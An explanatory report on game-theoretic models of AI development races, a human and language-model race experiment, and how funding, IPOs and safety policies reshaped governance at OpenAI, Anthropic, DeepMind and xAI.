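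s = min(1, Δ/e)

The danger of a short lead depends on the teams' enmity, meaning how much they dread each other's success. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e). If no team knows even that, it is s = μ/(ne). Both are capped at 1, and for a given capability both fall as teams or enmity increase. *Racing to the precipice* concludes in its abstract that extra teams and extra enmity can raise the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill (a small μ). But an extra team can also lower it. With μ = 1, low enmity (e = 0.1) and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to three lowers the average risk from about 39% to 37.5%,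 because the best of three teams is usually more capable and so chooses more safety.

More surprisingly, information makes the race in the model more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the average chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any capabilities and about 67% if each team knows its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk because it cannot win otherwise. Publishing all the capabilities leaves the chance at 67%. With less enmity (e = 0.5), the chance is 0% if nobody knows any capabilities, 56% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all are public, so publication undoes part of the harm from private knowledge.

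This is sometimes a reason to worry about developers publishing test scores, but not about them publishing their safety practices, because the information in the model concerns only capability. Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't respond to what a rival does.

### When a rule helps and when it harms

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) focuses on how companies respond to rivals. Companies from a large population meet in races of many rounds. In each round, a Safe company pays a cost and advances one step, while an Unsafe company pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1 and stands for speed, not safety. Companies also share a benefit each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. An Unsafe company loses everything with probability p, but the damage falls only on that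 company.

Between races, companies compare results and copy one another. If strategies A and B have payoffs f_A and f_B, a company using B switches to A with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(f_A − f_B)])

where β sets how strongly payoffs matter. At β = 0 the switch is a coin toss, and at a high β nearly every company copies the better performer. Researchers call such models evolutionary, but no company in them grows or disappears. What spreads is a strategy, through imitation. They are models of copying, and they say little about the selection that Alchian or Hannan and Freeman had in mind.

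The conditions for regulation are easiest to work out when the race is short, because the prize then matters far more than the benefit from each round. Payoffs here are measured in prizes per unit of time, where one unit is the time Safe companies take to finish. Two Safe companies each expect half a prize. Two Unsafe companies finish s times as fast, but the winner loses the prize with probability p, so each expects (1 − p)s/2. Companies as a group therefore do better by being Safe only if p is above 1 − 1/s.

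In a population split evenly between Safe and Unsafe companies, Safe spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). A Safe company earns ½ against another Safe company and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe company earns (1 − p)s against a Safe one and (1 − p)s/2 against another Unsafe one. Safe has the higher total only when p is above that threshold.

With s = 1.5, the two risk thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the companies as a group do better by putting speed ahead of safety, so a rule enforcing safety would leave them worse off. Above 78%, companies choose to be careful without a rule. Between the two, a rule helps because companies cut safety even though they would all be better off if none did. These comparisons count only the companies' payoffs. If accidents also hurt bystanders, a rule is worth having at some risks below 33%.

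Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts found that in some long races, companies settle on caution even though they would be better off taking more risks. A safety rule would then preserve the worse outcome. The case for regulation therefore depends on how risky the technology is and how soon someone will win, and regulators know neither early in a race.

### Regulators, auditors and the press as players

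The regulator in that model is a rule that an analyst switches on or off. *Trust AI Regulation?*, by Alalawi and colleagues, makes the regulator a player in a game with three populations. Users decide whether to trust an AI product, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to spend money on enforcement. Regulators with nothing to gain from enforcement save the money, and safe products and trust do not develop. In the model, it helps if governments reward regulators that do the job well, provided the product is not too risky for users. It also works for users to base their trust on how effective the regulator is, provided enforcement is not too expensive.

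*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) considers a government that cannot tell good audits from poor ones and pays auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies that expect a good audit behave well, so good auditors catch little and earn little, and nobody invests in better methods. The paper proposes paying auditors by default and withholding payment when evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught.

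*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves government out of its model. It was partly motivated by cases such as Google's AI search answer that recommended glue on pizza, which Google corrected after the mockery spread. In the game, creators make safe or unsafe products, and users can adopt every product, refuse every product, or follow a news outlet's recommendations. A good outlet investigates, identifies a creator correctly with probability q, and passes its costs on to its readers. A bad outlet is free and is right half the time.

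Safety costs a creator an extra c_c, and each adoption is worth b_c. Only readers of the good outlet treat safe and unsafe creators differently. If they make up a share x of users, then a creator gains from being safe when

x(2q − 1)b_c > c_c

In one of their examples, b_c is 0.4, safety costs creators 0.2 (c_c), and the good outlet is right 90% of the time (q). At least 62.5% of users must then read that outlet for safety to be worth its cost to creators. If the outlet is right only 70% of the time, safety isn't worth its cost even if everybody reads it. This arithmetic underlies their main result, that media pressure works only if the information is reliable and neither the news nor safety costs too much. With their standard settings, cooperation collapsed once reading the news cost users more than about 0.35, or safety cost creators more than about 0.25.

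The news also loses its readers once it has made most creators safe. In the same example, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and gives up 0.05 to read the news. Reading the news is better than refusing every product once about 30% of creators are safe, but adopting every product blindly is better still once about 88% are. Users then stop reading, unsafe creators return to exploit them, and the news becomes worth reading again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found cycles of this kind when half the creators were safe at the start, and a collapse into unsafe products that nobody adopts when 45% were.

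In a wider search of more than a million starting mixtures, with lower safety costs and higher news costs, 38.6% ended in that collapse. Simulations with a limited number of players who occasionally tried something new could escape it. The mechanism works only if customers bear the risk themselves and can go elsewhere, so it doesn't apply to harm to people who never used the product. The model also treats all news errors as random, whereas real outlets may be biased for or against AI.

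### A race between people

Little research had tested whether people in a race behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with members of Prolific, an online panel. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. The software paired players at random, and each played a company in a technological race.

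In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move of 1 step and an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

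Unsafe moves also raised the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was the fraction of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so losers always kept their round earnings.

### One nine-round race, worked by hand

If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 9 from the rounds and half the prize, so 59 in total. A player who is always Unsafe against an always-Safe rival finishes at 13.5 steps to 9 and earns 21.6 from the rounds plus 100, or 121.6, if no setback follows. The rival earns 5.4. If both are always Unsafe, each has 18 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, or 68, again subject to the setback. The expected totals are therefore:

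| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a player does better choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players even do slightly better than two Safe ones, so there is hardly a dilemma. At 60%, the best reply to a Safe rival is Safe and the best reply to an Unsafe rival is Unsafe. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do. The same holds at 90%, though the gain from matching an Unsafe rival is only 1.4 units.

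Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. Suppose one player makes a single Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe. That player wins by half a step and earns 2.4 for that round, 8 for the other eight rounds and the prize of 100, for a total of 110.4. One Unsafe move in nine carries a ninth of the maximum risk, or 10% in the riskiest group, so the expected total there is still 99.4, far above the 59 from always playing Safe. Unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can beat it with one Unsafe move.

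The result changes if the rival retaliates. If the rival starts Safe, the cheater starts Unsafe, and each then copies the other's last move, the two alternate, and after nine rounds the cheater has made five Unsafe moves and the rival four. The cheater's total is 114.4 before accounting for risk. The expected total is 76.3 at a maximum risk of 60% and 57.2 at 90%, so cheating is worthwhile at 60% but not at 90%. Even at 60%, the average gain is only about two or three units once the length of the race varies, because races with an even number of rounds end in a tie.

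Oddly, losing can be better than winning under these payoffs, because losers face no setback however many Unsafe moves they made. At 90%, a player who starts Safe against a rival who always plays Unsafe, and then copies the rival's moves, stays half a step behind throughout and is certain to earn 16.6. The winner's expected payoff is 11.8. A real developer that cuts corners and still comes second has no such protection.

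### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe at nearly the same rate in both cases, 56.4% and 55.8% of the time from the second round on. They also expected participants' risk preferences to predict Unsafe play, but these preferences, measured beforehand by a choice among six coin-toss gambles, did not predict it.

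The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing the early data. Participants in that group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But they took part months later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the differences between the three risk levels are too small to distinguish from chance.

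The other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose the analyses after seeing the results. The clearest is that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival did. In the fullest regression, participants who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing Unsafe next if their rival had just played Unsafe. The registered regression, which gives each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe, finds a ratio of about 1.3, which narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). That method may understate the effect, because the software paired people at random, so a pair's shared tendency may come from how the two treated each other in earlier rounds.

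The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being ahead was associated with less Unsafe play, with a p-value of 0.048, 0.113 or 0.064 depending on the regression. When the participant had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, participants who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler regression that doesn't separate these cases also gives a small effect in the opposite direction to the title's claim. People move ahead by playing Unsafe, so the effects of position and past behaviour are hard to separate. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causes, and fear as the motive is their interpretation of the choices.

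They then built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. When payoffs strongly affect which strategies spread, always Unsafe dominates at 10%, copying after an Unsafe start at 60%, and copying after a Safe start at 90%. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that the model predicts rates of Unsafe play of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9%. The human rates were 64%, 56% and 56%, a much smaller drop. The model comes close to them only when payoffs weakly affect which strategies spread and much of the behaviour is random, so it matches the direction of the results better than it explains them.

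The strategies resemble some AI companies' policies. A commitment to pause whatever rivals do is roughly "always Safe", and a policy with an exception for when competitors cut safety is roughly "start Safe, then copy". In this game, the unconditional pledge fails at every risk level, and the conditional one survives only when the risk to the company itself is very high. The comparison assumes that companies see each other's safety choices after every round, as the participants did. A developer that copies its rival and mistakes a Safe move for an Unsafe one would start an exchange of Unsafe moves that neither side wanted.

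### The same race between language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues ran the race again with language models as players. They compared seven models with the human data on the first five rounds, using 60 individual records per model. Each race was between copies of the same model. They also estimated which facts about a race best predicted a player's next move. The human average is unremarkable among the models, but the patterns behind the averages differ:

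| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1–5 | What best predicted the next move |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 56% | The rival's last move |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% | The gap between the players |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% | The rival's last move |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% | The maximum risk |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% | Nothing in particular |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 73% | The maximum risk |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 83% | The maximum risk |

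GPT-5.4-nano almost matches the human average, but its choices depended little on the rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy of itself, so the opponent's moves also tracked the risk, which makes the model seem to respond to its rival. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe 100% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 54% of the time when it was 90%, a much stronger reaction to the stated danger than people showed. Even for people, the prediction was only slightly better than guessing.

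The humans and the models differed most in the variety of their play. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among the humans. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly Safe patterns, and nearly all of the two Claude models' records fell into two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe. A simulation that filled an industry with copies of one model would therefore miss the mix of temperaments seen in the human experiment.

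The models' play depended far more on the risk tolerance described in their prompts than people's play did on their own risk tolerance. When the prompt described a company's executive as willing to take risks, the share of Unsafe moves was 50 to 98 percentage points higher than with the most cautious description. Models described as cautious mostly did not race. Human participants' taste for risk, measured by their choice of gamble, had almost no relation to their play (r = −0.015).

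The new trials also included races with more than two players, which the human experiment did not. In races of three, four and five, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, although the simplest reading of Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests it would. But each figure is based on 30 races, and the payoffs and prompt length changed along with the number of players.

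Results were mixed on whether players take more risks when they fall behind. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). With an executive described as risk-loving, it played Unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). Pham and colleagues think the order probably reversed because playing Unsafe often put players in the lead.

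It is unclear whether the seven models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of a smaller model that was not among them, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Its play also changed when the letters P and Q replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe", and the change depended on which letter stood for which move. The seven models may understand the race better, but nobody has shown that they do. Still, the trials show that the same payoffs can lead to very different behavior, so a payoff table alone is a poor guide to what a particular developer will do.

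### What the games leave out

Players in these games choose from a few options, usually one fast move and one careful one. A real developer can spend more on testing while shortening the test period, or guard a model closely and still release it early. The game above with the most options has four strategies, and the two conditional ones depend only on the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han say that real people probably adjust their behavior according to the size of the gap between them and a rival, which none of the four strategies can do.

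The rules also stay fixed during play. No company can lobby for a weaker law, merge with a rival, persuade investors to pay for a delay, or agree with the others to slow down together. These moves change the payoffs, and they may make up much of the competition between AI developers. Fernández Domingos and Han propose further experiments with monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns, to see whether these can interrupt an exchange of Unsafe moves before it becomes self-reinforcing.

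Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, criticise the field's common assumption that one winner takes everything. Several AI developers may coexist with different prices and specialities, as open and proprietary models already do. In the experiment, the prize was more than ten times what each of two Safe players earned from nine rounds, which is why it was worth cheating to gain half a step. Han and colleagues also want models in which users' trust and public scandals affect the pace of the race. The game with news outlets partly does this, but the AI creators in it never race one another.

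In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, but many of the dangers people worry about with AI would fall on others. Participants also answered to nobody, while a chief executive has a board, investors, and staff who may resign. Participants played once for a few pounds, so the results concern how individuals respond to a rival and don't show which companies would have grown if the races had continued.

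Regulators are the least developed actors in these models. Those in *Trust AI Regulation?* have some self-interest, since they weigh the cost of enforcement against a reward. But they don't compete with foreign regulators for companies, hope for jobs in the industry, or answer to a government that wants its national champion to win. A model that included these pressures might show that the race weakens its own remedy, a rule for the middle range of risk.

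## How has the need for money changed who controls the AI companies?

Unlike the players in those races, a frontier developer has to raise money, and whoever supplies it can ask for something in return. Control of a company consists of separate rights, such as the rights to appoint directors, dismiss the chief executive, receive the profits and set the purpose that directors must serve. An investor may insist on one of these and not care about the rest, so it helps to follow each separately.

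### OpenAI before 2024

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders included Altman and Musk. A nonprofit has no shareholders, nobody may take its profits, and its board usually chooses its own successors. Backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. In 2017 its leaders concluded they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a for-profit company in which he would own most of the shares, initially control the board and be chief executive. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. Musk disputes much of this history.

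In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investment but capped what each investor could earn. First-round backers could get back at most 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit gave up part of the profits but kept control. Its board governed the new arm and could dismiss the chief executive, and most board members had to have no stake in the business. Investors signed an agreement that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft's licences excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it.

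On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. As TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, so they could dismiss him even if investors objected. Microsoft had no board seat, but it offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom held valuable equity, threatened to leave. Amodei rejected a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic that month, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Altman returned as chief executive after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

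The nonprofit lost no legal rights in those five days and could still dismiss its chief executive, but everyone now knew that the staff might leave if it did. The episode was only partly the victory of money over safety that people often describe. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or finances. This is moderate evidence about why the board acted, because OpenAI was the firm's client and published only a summary of the review. The reversal is easier to explain, since the investors and employees who demanded it had a great deal of money at stake.

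### The conversion of 2025

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not become a more ordinary company within two years. The following March, the Japanese investor SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, to be cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. These penalties make the conversion a clear case of imposed change.

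In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a plan that would have given its nonprofit shares in a new public benefit corporation and ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop OpenAI from moving charitable assets into private hands. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the conversion to a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025.

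The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the new corporation. It received 26% of the shares, and a warrant for more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The attorneys general also set conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
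- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.
- The Delaware attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The Foundation lost its claim on everything above the investors' caps. Suppose those caps added up to $1 trillion. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received only what the company paid out beyond the first $1 trillion. With 26% of the shares and no warrant, it receives more than it would have under the old rules if total payouts are below about $1.35 trillion, and less if they are above. The Foundation therefore loses most from the exchange if AI makes a few investors extremely rich, which is the outcome OpenAI created the caps for.

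OpenAI's nonprofit lost the sole right to decide when the company has built AGI. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration, and Microsoft's rights to the technology run until 2032 whatever the panel decides. Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed to restructure, also got OpenAI to promise to buy $250 billion of its cloud services.

The safeguards also depend on the people who enforce them. At the time of the conversion, every director of the Foundation also sat on the corporation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Directors who are guiding a company towards a stock-market listing may find it hard to block one of its products. The agreement may not be final either. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI, finding it difficult to list at a reasonable price under its current structure, asked the attorneys general to modify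 the agreement.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Willison (2026) found that Anthropic promised in its earliest charter, from 2021, to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The prospectus of 26 October 2026 keeps the later purpose. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic wanted more than the legal form of a public benefit corporation because that form does not make directors answer to the public.

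Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the design. The Trust would choose one of five directors, then two, then three. It gained these seats over time and as Anthropic reached funding milestones, so raising money could increase the Trust's power. When it set up the Trust, Anthropic also created a board seat for investors.

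Critics doubted that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which drew on charter documents obtained from Delaware, gave the voting threshold for changing the Trust but did not resolve those concerns. Shortly before the listing, the blogger loops found no provision in the newer charter that lets shareholders override the Trust, but presumed that the Trust's own agreement, which is not public, contains one (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

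Anthropic's investors can abolish the Trust if a large majority of them agree, according to a paper described in Fortune that argues Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's. This power partly helps the Trust, because investors with a lawful way out have less need of a revolt like the one at OpenAI. But they can also threaten to use it, and the Trust may then avoid any decision that would provoke them.

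The Trust was slow to use its powers. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board when the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the majority to 14 April 2026, but his answer to whether the Trust really elects a majority is "Kinda". By October, loops reports, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant. Three of the six remaining directors were Trust appointees, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

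### What the listing changed

In December 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired a law firm to prepare for a listing. The company submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026, published the prospectus on 26 October and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

Anthropic created five classes of shares. The public buys Class A, with one vote each. Strategic partners, which thezvi notes include Google and Amazon, mostly hold Class N, which has the same economic rights but normally no vote. The Trust holds Class T, which lets it elect directors but has no economic rights. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

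Founders normally lose voting power when their company sells new shares. The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many shares Anthropic issues, so the company can keep raising money without the founders losing control. Each founder has one vote on how to cast the share's votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would need two other founders to agree with them.

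Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives the fullest breakdown of the new board. It is an aggregator's version of someone else's reporting, but thezvi also remarks that one of the Trust's seats is trickier than the others. The table compares the new board with the one loops described in October.

| Who fills the seat | Seats before the listing | Seats after the listing |
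|---|---|---|
| **The Trust alone** | 4, one of them vacant | 3 |
| **The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent** | 0 | 1 |
| **Common shareholders** | 2, held by Dario and Daniela Amodei | 0 as a separate group |
| **Preferred investors** | 1 | 0 |
| **All voting shareholders, of whom the founders have 50.1%** | 0 | 3 |

Outside investors therefore lost their guaranteed seat, and the founders gained the most. The Trust still elects and removes a majority of directors, according to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, but the founders are likely to control the committee that must approve the Trust's fourth director. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to act through the seven-member board, where a majority is four votes. The Trust can count on choosing only three directors, so a dismissal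 the founders opposed would depend on a director they had accepted.

Thezvi also reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The employees' votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, which should weaken any financial motive to overrule it. Still, insiders are now best placed to do so, whereas the early critics worried about investors.

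The Trust also elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Trust should become stronger as founders leave. Once most have gone, the Class F share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic then, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety.

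Investors can influence a company without voting rights. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Google's Class N shares give it no say over whether Anthropic delays a release, but a delay that cut revenue could cost Anthropic some of Google's funding. Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and it must make such payments whoever sits on its board.

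### What investors were told about safety

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports a broader warning in an earlier draft, that governance decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic also discloses the opposite risk, that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

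These passages do not commit Anthropic to slowing down or to keeping pace, but they give it some legal cover for a delay. Shareholders who bought after such a warning will struggle to claim that the company misled them. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model, an early example of the delays these shareholders had accepted.

The listing also changed which shareholders can go to court. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit and purpose only if they own at least 2% of its shares or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the listing, 2% would have been worth $30 billion. A charity or a hedge fund can now bring such a case with a fairly small holding, though directors' wide discretion would make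 it hard to win. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in claiming that public shareholders have no voice at all in how Anthropic operates, though they can never outvote the founders.

### DeepMind and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. In 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that the talks had ended without agreement. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind.

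DeepMind's accounts suggest that it had so little leverage because it depended on Google for money. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Its income came from other companies in Google's group. Google also owned all of DeepMind, so its founders could threaten to resign but, unlike Anthropic's founders, could not raise money for the company from another investor.

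The need for money does not easily explain why Musk's xAI gave up its public benefit status. The company registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC, and dropped that status by May 2024, the month it announced a $6 billion funding round. The timing is consistent with pressure from investors, but there is no record of them demanding the change. Anthropic later raised far more while keeping its public benefit status, so the form can hardly have been an obstacle to raising money. Musk had sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding purpose. xAI did not announce its own change, which became public only in August 2025. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose stock-market listing in June 2026 left power concentrated in Musk's hands.

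### Was it the money?

The need for capital best explains the changes in OpenAI's structure. The nonprofit could not sell shares, so it created an arm that could, and later investors wrote a further conversion into their contracts. They wanted shares with no limit on what they could earn more than they wanted votes. The conversion gave them those shares and left the nonprofit Foundation with the power to appoint the board.

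The need for money explains much less about who ended up with control. Anthropic raised a large sum around its listing and gave outside investors fewer guaranteed rights than before. It was not desperate for money, since thezvi counts about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, though it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. When investors compete to buy shares, founders can raise money and keep control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also lists the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors, as a model for Anthropic's arrangement. So Anthropic probably copied the design from other companies, although its founders still had to want it.

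The founders' ambitions are therefore a serious alternative explanation for Anthropic's share structure, since buyers of Class A shares had no reason to ask for a Class F share. Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Their nearly equal holdings also suggest that none of them designed the structure for personal dominance. But the founders would have written the same document whether they wanted to protect the mission or stay in charge, and only a decision that reduced their power could show which motive they had. At OpenAI, Altman received no shares in the conversion, which is evidence against personal wealth as his motive but not against a wish to run the company.

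The threat of a lawsuit from the attorneys general affected OpenAI's conversion more than Musk's lawsuit did. A judge refused in March 2025 to block the conversion at Musk's request, and his case had not reached trial when OpenAI completed the conversion. The attorneys general never sued, but OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talking to them. Investors had set the deadline for the conversion, and the attorneys general changed its terms.

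Tax and charity law is why the nonprofit could not pay investors directly and why the Foundation had to receive something valuable in exchange for its claims. But the law had been much the same since 2015, so it cannot explain why OpenAI changed in 2019 and 2025. It also explains nothing about xAI or Anthropic, because a benefit corporation pays the same taxes as an ordinary company.

Differences in bargaining power could explain all four histories, though four cases are too few to establish this. DeepMind had one owner and got no autonomy. OpenAI's board could not resist its staff and largest backer in 2023, and regained some power only when two public officials took an interest. Anthropic had many eager investors, and its founders kept control. But Anthropic set its share structure when conditions were very favorable. If its revenue falls short of what it has committed to spend on computing,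 the next large investor may ask the founders to give up the Class F share.

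## Why did AI companies rewrite their safety policies?

A company can change its safety framework much more easily than it can change who controls the company, which requires lawyers, investors and sometimes the consent of an attorney general. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions, five of them that year. It keeps a log of the changes, so its case is the easiest to follow.

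### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached a set capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, would need the next level's safeguards. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell which safeguards such models would need. If a model was about to reach the next level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

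Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it hoped the policy would push its own staff to get safeguards ready in time and lead rivals to adopt similar rules. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It expected that one company would struggle to build the safeguards for the highest levels and hoped that governments would be helping by then, so its pledge to pause relied partly on government action from the start.

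The pledge also had an exception, which was very narrow at first. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, quotes its successive wordings. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. In version 2.0, from October 2024, the exception applied if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic added that it would then press the US government to regulate.

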